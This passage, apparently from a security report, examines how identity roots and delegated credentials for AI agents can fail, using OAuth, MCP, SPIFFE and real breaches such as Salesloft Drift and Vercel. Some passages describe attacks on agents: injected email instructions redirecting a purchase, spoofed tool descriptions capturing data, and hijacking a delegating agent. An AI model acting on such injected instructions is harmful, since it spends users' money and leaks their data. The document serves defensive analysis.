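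South describes a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets an agent request approval for a sensitive action while it continues other work. Ana receives the request on her own device, with a message describing the action, and can answer hours later, so she has a better chance to think. But Otsuka and colleagues argue that this kind of approval cannot keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. It makes sense to reserve approval requests for the few actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and to let administrators set general rules for the rest.

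An MCP server can also ask the user for more details during a task, a feature called *elicitation*. NIST warns that she could reveal a password in response, which would let the agent act as her without a consent screen. South describes a safer variant in which the server sends her to a trusted web page in her own browser, so the password never passes through the agent's software.

### Registering an agent's software

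The name on Ana's consent screen comes from the program's registration with the authorization server. In older systems, a developer usually registered each program with each service in advance. That worked when a program connected to a handful of services, but an agent may discover a new tool during a task.

MCP's solution was *dynamic client registration*, which lets a program register itself and receive credentials immediately. South considers this a critical security flaw when the registration address is open to the public. Anyone can create any number of clients without linking them to a developer or company, so nobody can trace them. An attacker can also flood the server with registrations. The program still needs Ana's consent before it can read her calendar, but she may give it if the program has registered under a harmless-sounding name such as "Travel Assistant".

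MCP now recommends that a program identify itself by a web address, which makes impersonation harder. An attacker has to control the address he uses, so he can't use the real developer's without breaking into the developer's site. The authorization server can also refuse addresses it doesn't know. But controlling an address is weak evidence of honesty, because anyone can buy a domain with a plausible name.

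Inside a company, the stronger check is to have an accountable person register each agent. South describes a proposed extension to SCIM, a standard for creating and removing user accounts as staff join and leave. The extension would give each agent its own entry, with an owner and group memberships. An administrator could then see who asked for the agent and withdraw it when that person left or the project ended. Vendors including Microsoft and Okta sell registries of this kind, though South found that they worked poorly with one another.

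### The first secret, and attestation as an alternative

Registering a program doesn't prove that a particular running copy is the registered one. The copy needs a first credential to obtain its others, and someone has to supply it. Often a developer pastes an API key into a configuration file. According to NIST, companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs that many people can read.

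Checking every such secret by hand is unrealistic. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million accounts and keys belonging to software in companies, which found 144 of these for every human identity.

*Attestation* replaces the secret with evidence about the running program. The best-known framework is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which companies commonly run with software called SPIRE. It works roughly as follows:

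1. An administrator writes an entry saying which process counts as the booking agent. The entry might name a software image, a system account and a group of machines.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a signed statement from the cloud provider.
3. When the booking agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't have to present a secret. The helper gets the properties of the calling process from the operating system and compares them with the administrator's entries.
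4. If they match, the booking agent receives a signed identity document that expires soon, and the software keeps renewing it.

There is no longer a long-lived key to copy from a file. The roots are now the administrator's entry, the cloud provider's statement and the central server's signing key. If the administrator writes an entry that accepts any process on a machine, an intruder who runs a program there receives a genuine identity document in the booking agent's name. So somebody should review these entries carefully.

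Attestation also can't show what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". If someone slips false instructions into the booking agent's prompt, its process still matches the entry and its identity remains valid. South proposes adding information about the model, its version and its capabilities to an agent's identity, so that a verifier could take them into account. The usual document about a model is now a *model card*, which describes its training and intended use. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing in a model card proves that the model running is the one it describes.

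The other limit is that SPIFFE relies on its operator being able to control and inspect the machines. The airline can't inspect the servers at Ana's company, so it has to trust what the company says is running there. South sees this as a serious obstacle for agents meant to work across many organizations.

### Tools and agents that describe themselves

An agent often chooses a tool by reading its description. The owner of an MCP server writes the server's description, and the owner of an A2A agent writes its agent card. Anyone who can get a false description accepted can receive tasks and the data that comes with them. This can happen even when every authorization server works correctly, because Ana's assistant would send her travel plans itself.

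A signature on an agent card protects it only against tampering. Otsuka and colleagues also found that MCP leaves identity out of its scope by design. Suppose a card offers "Fare Search by Northern Travel" and has a valid signature. The assistant needs information from a source independent of the card's owner to connect the signing key with the real Northern Travel. If it fetches the key from an address given in the card, it has only checked the owner's statements against each other, as passport staff did in the GAO's tests.

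The company can confirm the key with a known contact at Northern Travel, or fetch it from a web domain named in their contract. It can then put the agent on an approved list and record who approved it. A directory can help by checking that a publisher controls the domain under which it lists a tool. This check establishes who published the tool, but not whether the tool does what its description says. The company can partly check that by running a trial with harmless data and by watching for changes after approval, since an owner can rewrite a description at any time.

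### The issuer's signing key

An authorization server signs tokens with a private key, and verifiers check the signatures with the matching public key. Whoever has the private key can create a token in anyone's name, for any purpose the verifiers accept. A forger with the key can therefore create a token in Ana's name without her passport, login or consent.

Each verifier's decision to trust an issuer's public key is a root, and it can be wrong even if nobody steals the matching signing key. For example, an engineer might copy a test server's public key into the live system. Anyone with access to the test server could then sign tokens that the live system would accept. A stolen signing key is not in itself a false root, since the issuer was entitled to it.

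A forged token passes inspection because its signature is valid, but it can be detected by comparing it with a separate record. The issuer can log every token it creates, and the verifiers can log every token they accept. A token that appears only in the verifiers' logs is suspect. This check fails if the intruder can also write to the issuer's log, so the log and the signing key should be under separate control.

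In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) drafted recommendations on these risks for US agencies and cloud providers. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* describes their concern with how organizations protect, validate and revoke tokens. In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec (2026) compared the draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source authorization server. The draft's suggestions included replacing signing keys automatically and being able to revoke specific tokens. Regular replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful, if verifiers stop accepting the old one. NIST (2026) announced the final guidelines on 15 September.

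### Carry the assurance level inside the token

The airline can't tell from the booking agent's permission whether Ana's company confirmed her passport with its issuer or reset her password after a phone call, so it has to treat both cases alike.

The company could write the assurance level into the token. The airline could then sell an $80 ticket on weak evidence but ask for IAL2 before selling one for $8,000. This would give later issuers a choice that passport offices lacked, because birth certificates came with no summary of the evidence behind them.

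NIST already requires something like this between organizations. An issuer that offers several ways to reach IAL2 must record which one each person used and tell the organizations that rely on its checks. The issuer can do so in a signed statement, through a query service or under its agreement with those organizations. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) covers the signed statements that organizations exchange about people who log in. In an agent chain, the token is the best place for this information, because the next issuer may have no agreement with the first and no time to make a query.

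A useful label would need more than a single number. The company could state:

- how it checked Ana's identity, and when;
- whether anyone has reset her login since, and on what evidence;
- how she logged in when she gave consent;
- how each program in the chain was registered, and whether it used attestation or a shared secret.

NIST's identity proofing levels rate how thoroughly a person's identity has been checked, so the company and the airline would have to agree on their own scale for software. The lowest level could be self-registration, followed by control of a known web domain, with a named owner and attestation at the top.

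When an issuer creates a new credential from an old one, the level on the new label should also be no higher than that of the weakest evidence the credential relies on. If Ana passed an IAL2 check but the helpdesk later reset her login on the strength of her date of birth, the tokens she approves afterwards should carry the reset's lower level. An issuer may raise the level only by checking fresh evidence from outside the chain, so two agents that vouch for Ana because of the same reset shouldn't raise it. Without this rule, a weak root would seem to gain strength at each hop, as the doubtful birth certificate did when it was used to get a passport.

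To rely on the label, the airline has to trust the company to grade itself honestly, which in practice means audits or penalties in their agreement. The grade describes how carefully someone checked, but a careful check can still be wrong. An impostor who passed an IAL2 check would have an IAL2 label on every token. Issuers therefore need a way to correct such mistakes, and NIST requires them to have a way to tell other organizations about suspected and confirmed fraud.

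### What stronger checks cost

Someone who needs an IAL3 credential has to visit a controlled site or kiosk, and a posted code takes days to arrive. Ana could lose the $800 seat while she waits. NIST also expects an IAL3 issuer to provide a secure setting, trained staff, protected computers and equipment to collect biometrics. These requirements may be reasonable for someone who can approve million-dollar payments, but they would be excessive for an agent that looks up public fares.

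Stronger checks also expose more personal information. At IAL3 the issuer keeps a biometric sample, and if someone steals the record, Ana can't change her face as she could change a password. Issuers may also record their interviews with applicants, though they must obtain consent and publish how long they keep the recordings. The label in the token also reveals personal information. An airline doesn't need to know that Ana forgot her password in March, so a grade or a yes-or-no answer may serve it better than a full history.

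Honest people can fail a strict identity check because they are homeless, have changed their names or never had the right documents. NIST provides for *trusted referees*, trained staff who can make a judgement when an applicant can't meet the normal requirements, and *applicant references*, people who can vouch for the applicant's identity or circumstances. Both could have helped Woods, who had real papers but couldn't answer the bank's questions.

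An impostor will also say that he has lost his papers, so the exception can become the easiest way in. NIST tells issuers to design their options to give comparable assurance overall. This is difficult because a referee has to help people who lack the usual documents without accepting any plausible story, which would recreate the helpdesk problem. A code sent by post has the same weakness on a smaller scale. NIST considers it a reasonable defence against bulk fraud but warns that a relative or close associate could intercept it.

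A company can reduce these burdens by matching the strength of the check to what the credential allows. Ana could start with permission to search for flights and read her calendar, and go through a stronger check only when she first wants to delegate spending. An employee without the usual papers could then start working with an agent immediately, within limits, while a referee reviewed her case.

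### Where NIST's work on agent identity stood in late 2026

NIST had rules for checking people and recommendations for protecting tokens, but no finished guide to combining them for agents. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues consisted mostly of questions, including how a company should identify its agents and what information about an agent is essential. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a conference talk on 10 November, reported that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and described the demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence as still planned.

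In the meantime, NIST was publishing blog posts. *Back to the Future* appeared in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. NIST also planned an online resource hub and formal publications.

The project initially leaves out some of the hardest roots. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the concept paper, the project does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources or manage their access, though later phases may. It would therefore help Ana's company with its own assistant sooner than with an unfamiliar travel agent found online. NIST considers consumer uses harder than corporate ones because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

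In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

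## Work out how far a weak root reaches

A list of roots shows where an impostor could get in. To see what the impostor could do next, a designer can draw the system as a graph and follow its edges outward from each root.

### Draw the graph

A graph can show how far a weak root reaches. Each issuer and credential is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another wherever control of the first helps someone obtain the second. The *reach* of a root is everything the arrows lead to from it. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026), a security company's analysis of a break-in at the cloud company Vercel, calls the idea behind such arrows the Clean Source Principle: a resource is only as secure as everything that controls it. A Vercel employee clicked through a consent screen for an AI tool, which added an arrow that nobody mapped.

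Agents also delegate further while they work, so a drawing of the graph soon goes out of date. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes keeping the graph as a live record of who has delegated what and having the system check it at each request.

A compromised issuer can do more damage than a compromised agent. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) models the two separately. Someone who controls an issuer can create credentials for every service in its domain, while someone who controls a single agent reaches only the credentials derived from that agent's own. A company can limit the damage from a compromised issuer by dividing its services among several independent issuers, and from a compromised agent by keeping the delegation chains beneath it short. In 195 of 230 small synthetic systems, planning the division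 and the chains together gave less expected damage than fixing the division first.

The division may not exist in practice. If payroll and travel have separate issuers but both also accept logins from one shared service, whoever controls that service can reach both.

Some arrows work only in combination. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) marks on its graphs whether an account requires several proofs together or accepts any one of them. The account's security score is that of its strongest proof if all are required, and that of its weakest if any one is enough. Ana needs both her password and a phone code to log in, but the helpdesk can replace both, so the graph needs an arrow for account recovery as well as for login.

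### Delegation and fresh issuance

An arrow can stand for either *delegation* or *fresh issuance*. In delegation, a party passes on part of a permission it already holds, as the assistant did when it gave the booking agent $800 of its $1,500. In fresh issuance, an issuer accepts one credential as evidence and grants another under its own rules, as a passport office does with a birth certificate. You can tell them apart by asking what would happen if the earlier credential had permitted less. A delegated permission might have to shrink too, but a passport would not, because a birth certificate doesn't permit travel.

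*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that reach never grows along a delegation chain, provided that every hop narrows the scope and the system counts what the chain has already used. Each agent may touch only resources its parent may touch, and its remaining budget is no larger than its parent's, so any action within its limits is also within its parent's. An impostor who controls Ana's account therefore can't exceed her $10,000 monthly limit by delegating. The guarantee fails if any hop widens the permission, which is one form of what Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call authority drift in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

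Fresh issuance has no such ceiling, because the new issuer decides what the new credential permits. A holder can therefore use a weak credential to get a stronger one, which is how the breeder-document problem arises.

Password resets show how easily this happens in software. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes how a service typically sends a code or link to the registered email address or phone number, and accepts whoever uses it as the account's owner. Suppose Ana lets an agent read her mail but not send any. The delegation is correct, since the agent gets less access than she has. But the agent can now read reset codes and use them to take over any account that requires only her mailbox for a reset. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) maps such links between online accounts. In one of its examples, anyone logged in to a Gmail account could open the linked Expedia account without further authentication.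 Its graph also covers cases where several accounts together supply what an attacker needs to open another.

The US government uses fresh issuance deliberately. Its employees carry smart cards, which don't work well with phones. NIST's draft *Guidelines for Derived Personal Identity Verification (PIV) Credentials* (Ferraiolo, Regenscheid and Fenton, 2024) allows an employee to log in with the card to get a second credential for her phone. The agency does not have to repeat identity proofing, and the new credential has the card's assurance level, IAL3. This saves a lot of money, but any mistake in the original proofing carries over to the new credential. NIST limits the spread by allowing only the card, never a derived credential, to serve as evidence for further derived credentials.

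Agent systems now do the same across companies. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that an extension for this was stable, under the slogan "Authorize once, inherit everywhere". It relies on a draft standard by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. If Ana's company adopted it, the process would run as follows:

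1. Ana logs in once at her company's *identity provider*, the service that confirms who its users are.
2. Her agent's software asks the identity provider for a signed grant addressed to a particular tool's authorization server.
3. That authorization server checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token. If Ana has no account there, it may create one from the details in the grant.
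4. The tool accepts the access token. It has no direct trust relationship with the identity provider.

Ana doesn't see a separate consent screen for each tool. This reduces consent fatigue and gives administrators one place to set policy and one audit trail. It also lets an impostor who gets through her login once reach every tool the company has approved for her. The identity provider can require a stronger login before it issues a grant, but that won't expose an impostor who opened the account and set up the login himself.

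### The logic of "speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives rules for working out whose request a computer has received. It treats people, machines and cryptographic keys as *principals*, which can "say" things. Principal A *speaks for* principal B if, whenever A says something, we may believe that B says it too.

The *handoff rule* governs how this relation passes on. If A already speaks for B, and A says that C speaks for B, then C speaks for B. Here is how a verifier could use it to accept a request from Ana:

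1. The login service's key speaks for Ana. (The verifier's administrator configured this.)
2. The login service's key says that Key 7 speaks for Ana. (The verifier checked the signature.)
3. Therefore Key 7 speaks for Ana. (Handoff rule.)
4. Key 7 says "buy the ticket". (The verifier checked this signature too.)
5. Therefore Ana says "buy the ticket".

With ⇒ for "speaks for", L for the login service's key and K for Key 7, the first three lines are: L ⇒ Ana; L says (K ⇒ Ana); therefore K ⇒ Ana. Delegation to an agent repeats the pattern. Key 7 vouches for the assistant's key, which vouches for the booking agent's. The basic form of "speaks for" covers everything Ana could say. Lampson and colleagues mention a qualified form that covers only certain statements, and Ana's $800 limit would need something like it.

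Suppose an impostor has persuaded the helpdesk to reset Ana's login, and Key 7 is on his laptop. The login service's signature on the statement in line 2 and Key 7's signature on the request are both genuine. Every line still follows from the ones before it, but Ana didn't make the request. Line 1 is the false premise, because the login service does not speak for Ana when it authenticates someone else as her.

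Philosophers call such an argument valid but unsound. Rechecking its steps reveals no mistake because they contain none, and adding another agent to the chain only adds another valid step. A tenth signature check therefore gives the airline no more evidence about who phoned the helpdesk than the first did.

The logic still requires trust, as Lampson and colleagues acknowledge. They write of statements made directly on a channel, such as a key or a terminal line, that "we simply take such facts as assumptions". With the logic, a designer can list the assumptions behind each decision.

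By the same logic, a conclusion expires with its shortest-lived premise, so if Ana's login expires at six o'clock, everything that depends on it should expire by then. But a newly issued credential can outlast the login, because its issuer makes a new statement with its own expiry time. In Parecki and colleagues' sample messages, the identity provider's grant lasts 1,000 seconds, but the access token that the next server issues in exchange lasts a day.

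### A worked example with numbers

The probabilities below are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose an impostor wants to spend Ana's money, and any one of three roots would let him do it:

| Root | Chance that it accepts him | Money it reaches | Chance × money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.001 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Account recovery | 0.05 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Software registration, including Ana's consent | 0.02 | $1,500 | $30 |

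If he tries all three and the outcomes are independent, he fails only if all three refuse him. His chance of success is therefore

1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.070, or about 7.0%.

A perfect login would lower this only to 6.9%. Cutting the recovery figure from 0.05 to 0.005 would lower it to 2.6%, so the company should spend its money on the helpdesk. The last column of the table also supports this choice, since recovery accounts for $500 of the $540 total. That column uses Taipale and Lainio's method, which multiplies the probability of each compromise by the damage it could do and adds up the results.

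The outcomes of the three attempts might not be independent, since an impostor who knows a lot about Ana may do well at all three. Whatever the relationship, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 5%, the largest single figure, and 7.1%, the sum of all three. Repeated attempts would make much more difference. If each call to the helpdesk had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten calls succeeds would be about 40%.

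Later signature checks don't lower the 7.0%, because the impostor's tokens are genuine and pass every time. But suppose that before taking payment, the airline asks Ana's company to confirm the purchase with her through a phone number that the helpdesk can't change. If this catches 80% of impostors, the 7.0% falls to 1.4%.

A second check that also caught 80%, independently of the first, would lower it to about 0.3%. If the second check used the same phone number, it might catch nobody new. Even a check with the original source can miss a false identity such as Sergey Cherkasov's, because his birth certificate would have matched the register.

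Designers sometimes also use the same formula to add up reasons for trusting an agent. In *NostrAgent* (2026), agents vouch for one another with a stated confidence, and the system combines all the paths from one agent to another as if each were independent evidence. With its default settings, a path of two endorsements at confidence 0.9 gives a trust score of about 0.20, and three such paths give 0.49. If all three paths rely on the same mistaken registration, the extra 0.29 has no basis. *NostrAgent* calculates a limit on the error from assuming independence, but a designer who uses such a score should still trace the paths back and count the separate roots.

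### False root or stolen credential

A false root and a stolen credential can look identical to a verifier, since both put a genuine credential in the wrong hands. They differ in how much of the graph becomes suspect, because a false root was wrong from the start, while a stolen credential was sound until the theft.

| | False root | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The issuer's check | The holder's control of the credential |
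| What becomes suspect | Everything that anyone obtained with it, from the day of issue | What the thief obtained with it, from the day of the theft |
| What to repair | The credential and the check that let it through | The credential and the leak |

NIST's rules for government smart cards follow this distinction fairly closely. According to NIST's *Life Cycle Activities and Related Requirements*, the loss or theft of a card does not usually cancel the credentials derived from it. Someone whose card is stolen can keep using a phone credential she had already derived from it. But if the agency closes her identity account, it must cancel all the derived credentials.

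A theft can also create a false root. If the thief uses the card to set up a credential on his own phone, the agency has issued that credential on false evidence, and it may keep working after the agency cancels the card. NIST therefore recommends checking whether anyone added a derived credential recently, typically within the past seven days. That window is reasonable if people report lost cards promptly, but too short if a thief copies a software key and nobody notices for a month. An agent system should therefore check for credentials added since the earliest date the theft could have happened.

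Investigators often won't know at first which failure they are dealing with. Until they do, it is safer to treat everything below the credential as suspect.

### Where the comparison with identity documents holds and fails

The comparison is accurate about how weak evidence gets hidden. The embassy officer looked at Cherkasov's earlier visa without seeing the evidence behind it. Similarly, a payment tool checks the form of a token but does not receive the evidence the first issuer relied on, because the token carries that issuer's authority instead.

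Tokens are much harder to forge than paper certificates, though. A verifier with the right public key can reject a counterfeit automatically, whereas a clerk has to recognise one of thousands of certificate designs. An attacker therefore has more reason to steal a genuine token or trick an issuer into granting one.

Most tokens also expire within hours or days, while a birth certificate lasts for life. Expiry helps more against theft than against a false root. A thief with a copied token loses access when it expires, but an impostor who controls Ana's account can log in and get a new one. Long-lived API keys lack this protection against theft.

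Issuers can cancel tokens centrally, too. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which revoking a parent's credential immediately cancels every credential delegated beneath it. A passport office, by contrast, can't close the bank accounts that people opened with a passport. Few existing systems do anything similar to what *AgentKernel* proposes. Surapani and colleagues describe the revocation of fixed API keys as manual and irregular, and say that the revocation of OAuth tokens depends on how a company has set up its system. Even AgentKernel's method would need the airline's cooperation to cancel a token that the airline had issued.

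Cherkasov took eleven months to get from a birth certificate to Brazilian identity papers under a false identity, and another seven years to get a US visa. But an agent can pass a permission through four hops in seconds, so an impostor may finish before anyone notices, even if every token expires within an hour.

The passport comparison fails most seriously when an agent goes wrong after being properly authorized. Unlike a passport, an agent reads messages and acts on them. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, but the inbox may also contain an attacker's instructions. If a message tricks the booking agent into buying a ticket for a stranger, the agent still holds the right credential, and nobody has deceived an issuer or stolen a credential. The token doesn't change either, because Ibrahim and Li note that its contents are fixed when it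 is issued.

The trouble can also start further up the chain. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a user who delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. If an attacker takes over A after it has delegated, B and C still have valid credentials, and a tool that checks only C will accept its request. A perfect check of Ana's passport would not prevent this, because the account at the root is hers and she did approve the trip. *Agent-ZTA* proposes checking the condition of each relevant agent in the chain on every request, and refusing the request if that information is missing or out of date. It separates the most an agent may ever do under its grant from what it may do at the moment, so the system can restrict C without cancelling its credential. The paper presents worked examples rather than a tested system, and another program has to detect the attack on A first.

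## Breaches that spread through permissions granted to AI tools

Attackers have used valid credentials that companies granted to AI products to reach those companies' data. In most of the cases below, the credential was issued to the right party and stolen later, so these breaches are good evidence of how access spreads between systems but weak evidence of how often the first check fails. Breach reports probably also understate false roots. Companies often notice a theft because an account starts behaving differently, but an account that an impostor has held from the start has no earlier legitimate behaviour for comparison.

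Some of the credentials also had *excessive scope*, meaning they permitted more than their job required.

| Case | What failed first | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, an AI sales chatbot | Unknown; the intruder later took customers' tokens | Stolen credentials |
| Vercel, a hosting company | Theft at an AI tool that an employee had connected | Stolen credential, excessive scope |
| Application secrets on GitHub | Developers left secrets in public code | Stolen credentials |
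| Qubole, a data-processing supplier | Unknown; the intruder had the supplier's credentials | Stolen credentials |
| Northflank and Trigger.dev, which run customers' software | Not public | Cannot be classified |
| Railway, a hosting company | A flaw let an intruder read a build server's files | Stolen credential, excessive scope |
| Defang, a deployment company | Unknown; the intruder acted as a test program | Excessive scope, probably after a theft |
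| WorkOS, a supplier of login services | A live system accepted a guessable credential | Closest to a false root |

None of these breaches is known to have passed through a chain of agents like the one that books Ana's flight. Most involved a single grant from a company to a supplier that held similar grants from many other companies.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own clients, deals and support requests. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

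The intrusion began months before anyone misused those tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), an intruder had access from March to June 2025 to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

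The Google advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The requests passed Salesforce's checks because they carried valid tokens for a program that Salesforce customers had approved.

The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data-storage company Snowflake. Google's investigators concluded that collecting credentials was the intruder's main purpose. A token that gave access only to Salesforce could therefore lead to a company's other systems, because the Salesforce records contained keys. A graph of the system's permissions would not include this route unless it also showed where people had stored credentials.

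Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent*. Google analyst Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. He said in August that current investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, had not found anyone using the keys found in the Salesforce data. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected.

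Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. The next day, it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active access tokens and *refresh tokens*, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Google said the attacks then stopped. But the attackers still had the copied data, so customers had to find and replace any keys in it.

Salesloft initially said that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

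The email tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company. The software company Elastic found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce data.

*First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), by the login company Okta, credits a short list of security controls with protecting Okta from the Drift breach and a later one at Gainsight, another software supplier. Okta had required these controls from its critical suppliers since late 2023. This is Okta's own assessment, but it suggests that customers could limit their exposure even when a supplier failed.

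The Drift breach was a theft. Customers had approved the real Drift, so it would have passed a stricter identity check at that moment too.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

In its incident bulletin, Vercel (2026) describes how access spread from an outside AI tool to its customers' secrets:

1. An attacker compromised Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used.
2. The attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
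3. Control of the Google account led to the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's internal systems and read customers' *environment variables*, settings that a program reads when it runs and that often include keys and passwords.

Other companies have supplied details that Vercel's bulletin does not confirm. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai's *Security Update* states that the attacker appears to have used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Context.ai had an interest in pointing out its user's part in the breach, but in both accounts access spread from Context.ai to Google and then to Vercel.

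If Context.ai's account is right, this was a theft, and the excessive scope of the permissions made it worse. A real employee had approved the real Context.ai, so the grant at the root of the chain was genuine. The first check was still weak, because one employee could give an outside tool broad access to a company account with a click. Requiring an administrator's approval might have stopped or narrowed the grant.

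Vercel's bulletin does not explain how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. If the attacker used the employee's mailbox to reset a password, the new login was a false root, and revoking Context.ai's token would not have revoked that login.

Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which stored it so that nobody could read it back. The attacker could decrypt variables without this mark. The protection therefore limited the damage after the attacker reached internal systems, but only for customers who had used it. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults for managing variables.

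Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. It also found a few compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the breach. The Context.ai compromise may have affected hundreds of users at many other organizations. Vercel and several other companies confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers to install in their own programs.

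Vercel published its first notice on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October. In the meantime, it warned customers to replace stolen keys before deleting a project, because a stolen key could still give access to the system it belonged to after the project was deleted.

### Credentials that belong to a program or supplier

The Drift and Vercel intruders used tokens that customers or employees had granted. An attacker can sometimes do without a user's token by stealing the credential a program uses to identify itself. For OAuth programs, this credential is often an *application secret*, which works much like a password.

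Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, an attack framework built on AI agents, to search GitHub for these secrets. The agents then acted as the programs the secrets belonged to. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, someone at a single internet address used valid application credentials to sign in to other organizations' accounts. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from Microsoft's cloud storage and used the victim's AI services.

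The authorization server checked only the secret, and the program already had its permissions, so no user had to approve anything. These were thefts of carelessly stored secrets, and checking the identities of the programs' users more carefully would not have prevented them.

*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes a breach that spread from Qubole to its customers' Amazon cloud accounts. The customers had created roles, which are sets of permissions that another party can take on, and configured them to trust Qubole's account. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used credentials from Qubole's account to take on those roles. The cloud service allowed this because each customer had already chosen to trust Qubole. The intruder then read stored data, collected secrets and tested further credentials found there.

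The security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity at several of its customers and recognized it as one attack. A single customer might have found the attack harder to recognize, because it would have seen only a trusted supplier using a role created for that supplier.

### Platforms that store many customers' keys

Developers often run their AI software on another company's platform and store their keys there. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. They added three more in early November, including Trigger.dev.

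Northflank's security alert came at 11:43 UTC on 30 October, and its engineers made their first network change 19 minutes later. At 13:40, it told customers to replace their environment variables immediately. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) soon added, "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted." By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that intruders had used their AI keys.

The day after the alert, KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reported that the company had not said how the intruders got in, how many customers were affected or which AI providers' keys they had used. Trigger.dev disclosed even less. Allam's *Security Disclosure* (2026) confirmed that an attacker had reached some organizations' environment variables and that Trigger.dev had blocked the method and emailed the account owners. These reports give too little detail to classify either breach, but they confirm that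 an intruder at one platform can reach keys that belong to many companies.

Railway published a much fuller account of its breach. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) traces the breach to a credential that an intruder took from a build server, a machine that prepares customers' code to run. Railway meant the credential only for build work, such as uploading finished software. But an internal scheduling system also accepted it and let the intruder read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's own source code.

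The stolen credential gave too much access because the scheduling system treated it as a trusted client's, a use Railway had not intended. Railway had limited some other credentials more tightly. The GitHub tokens in the build records were read-only, and each worked for a single customer's code. Railway found no sign that the intruder had downloaded customers' code.

The intruder took the build credential at 07:28 UTC on 20 October. An alert reached an engineer six and a half hours later, and Railway replaced the credential at 17:28. By then the intruder had the source code and could look for other ways in. Railway did not fully remove him until 09:24 the next day. He decrypted secrets from at most 1.85 percent of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. The company believes he wanted keys to AI services so he could sell them.

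### Defang's trusted release tag

A weak check in the middle of a chain can also turn a small permission into a larger one. Defang used a separate program on GitHub for development and testing, which had access to two of the company's code repositories and more permissions than it needed. Defang (2026) reports that on 12 November an attacker acted as this program, added code to one of the repositories and labelled it as a release. The company has not explained how the attacker gained control of the program.

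Defang's live system accepted any release label without checking whether someone entitled to approve a release had done so. Because the attacker's code had a real label, the system ran it with access to the company's live credentials, which he copied and used to download the main database.

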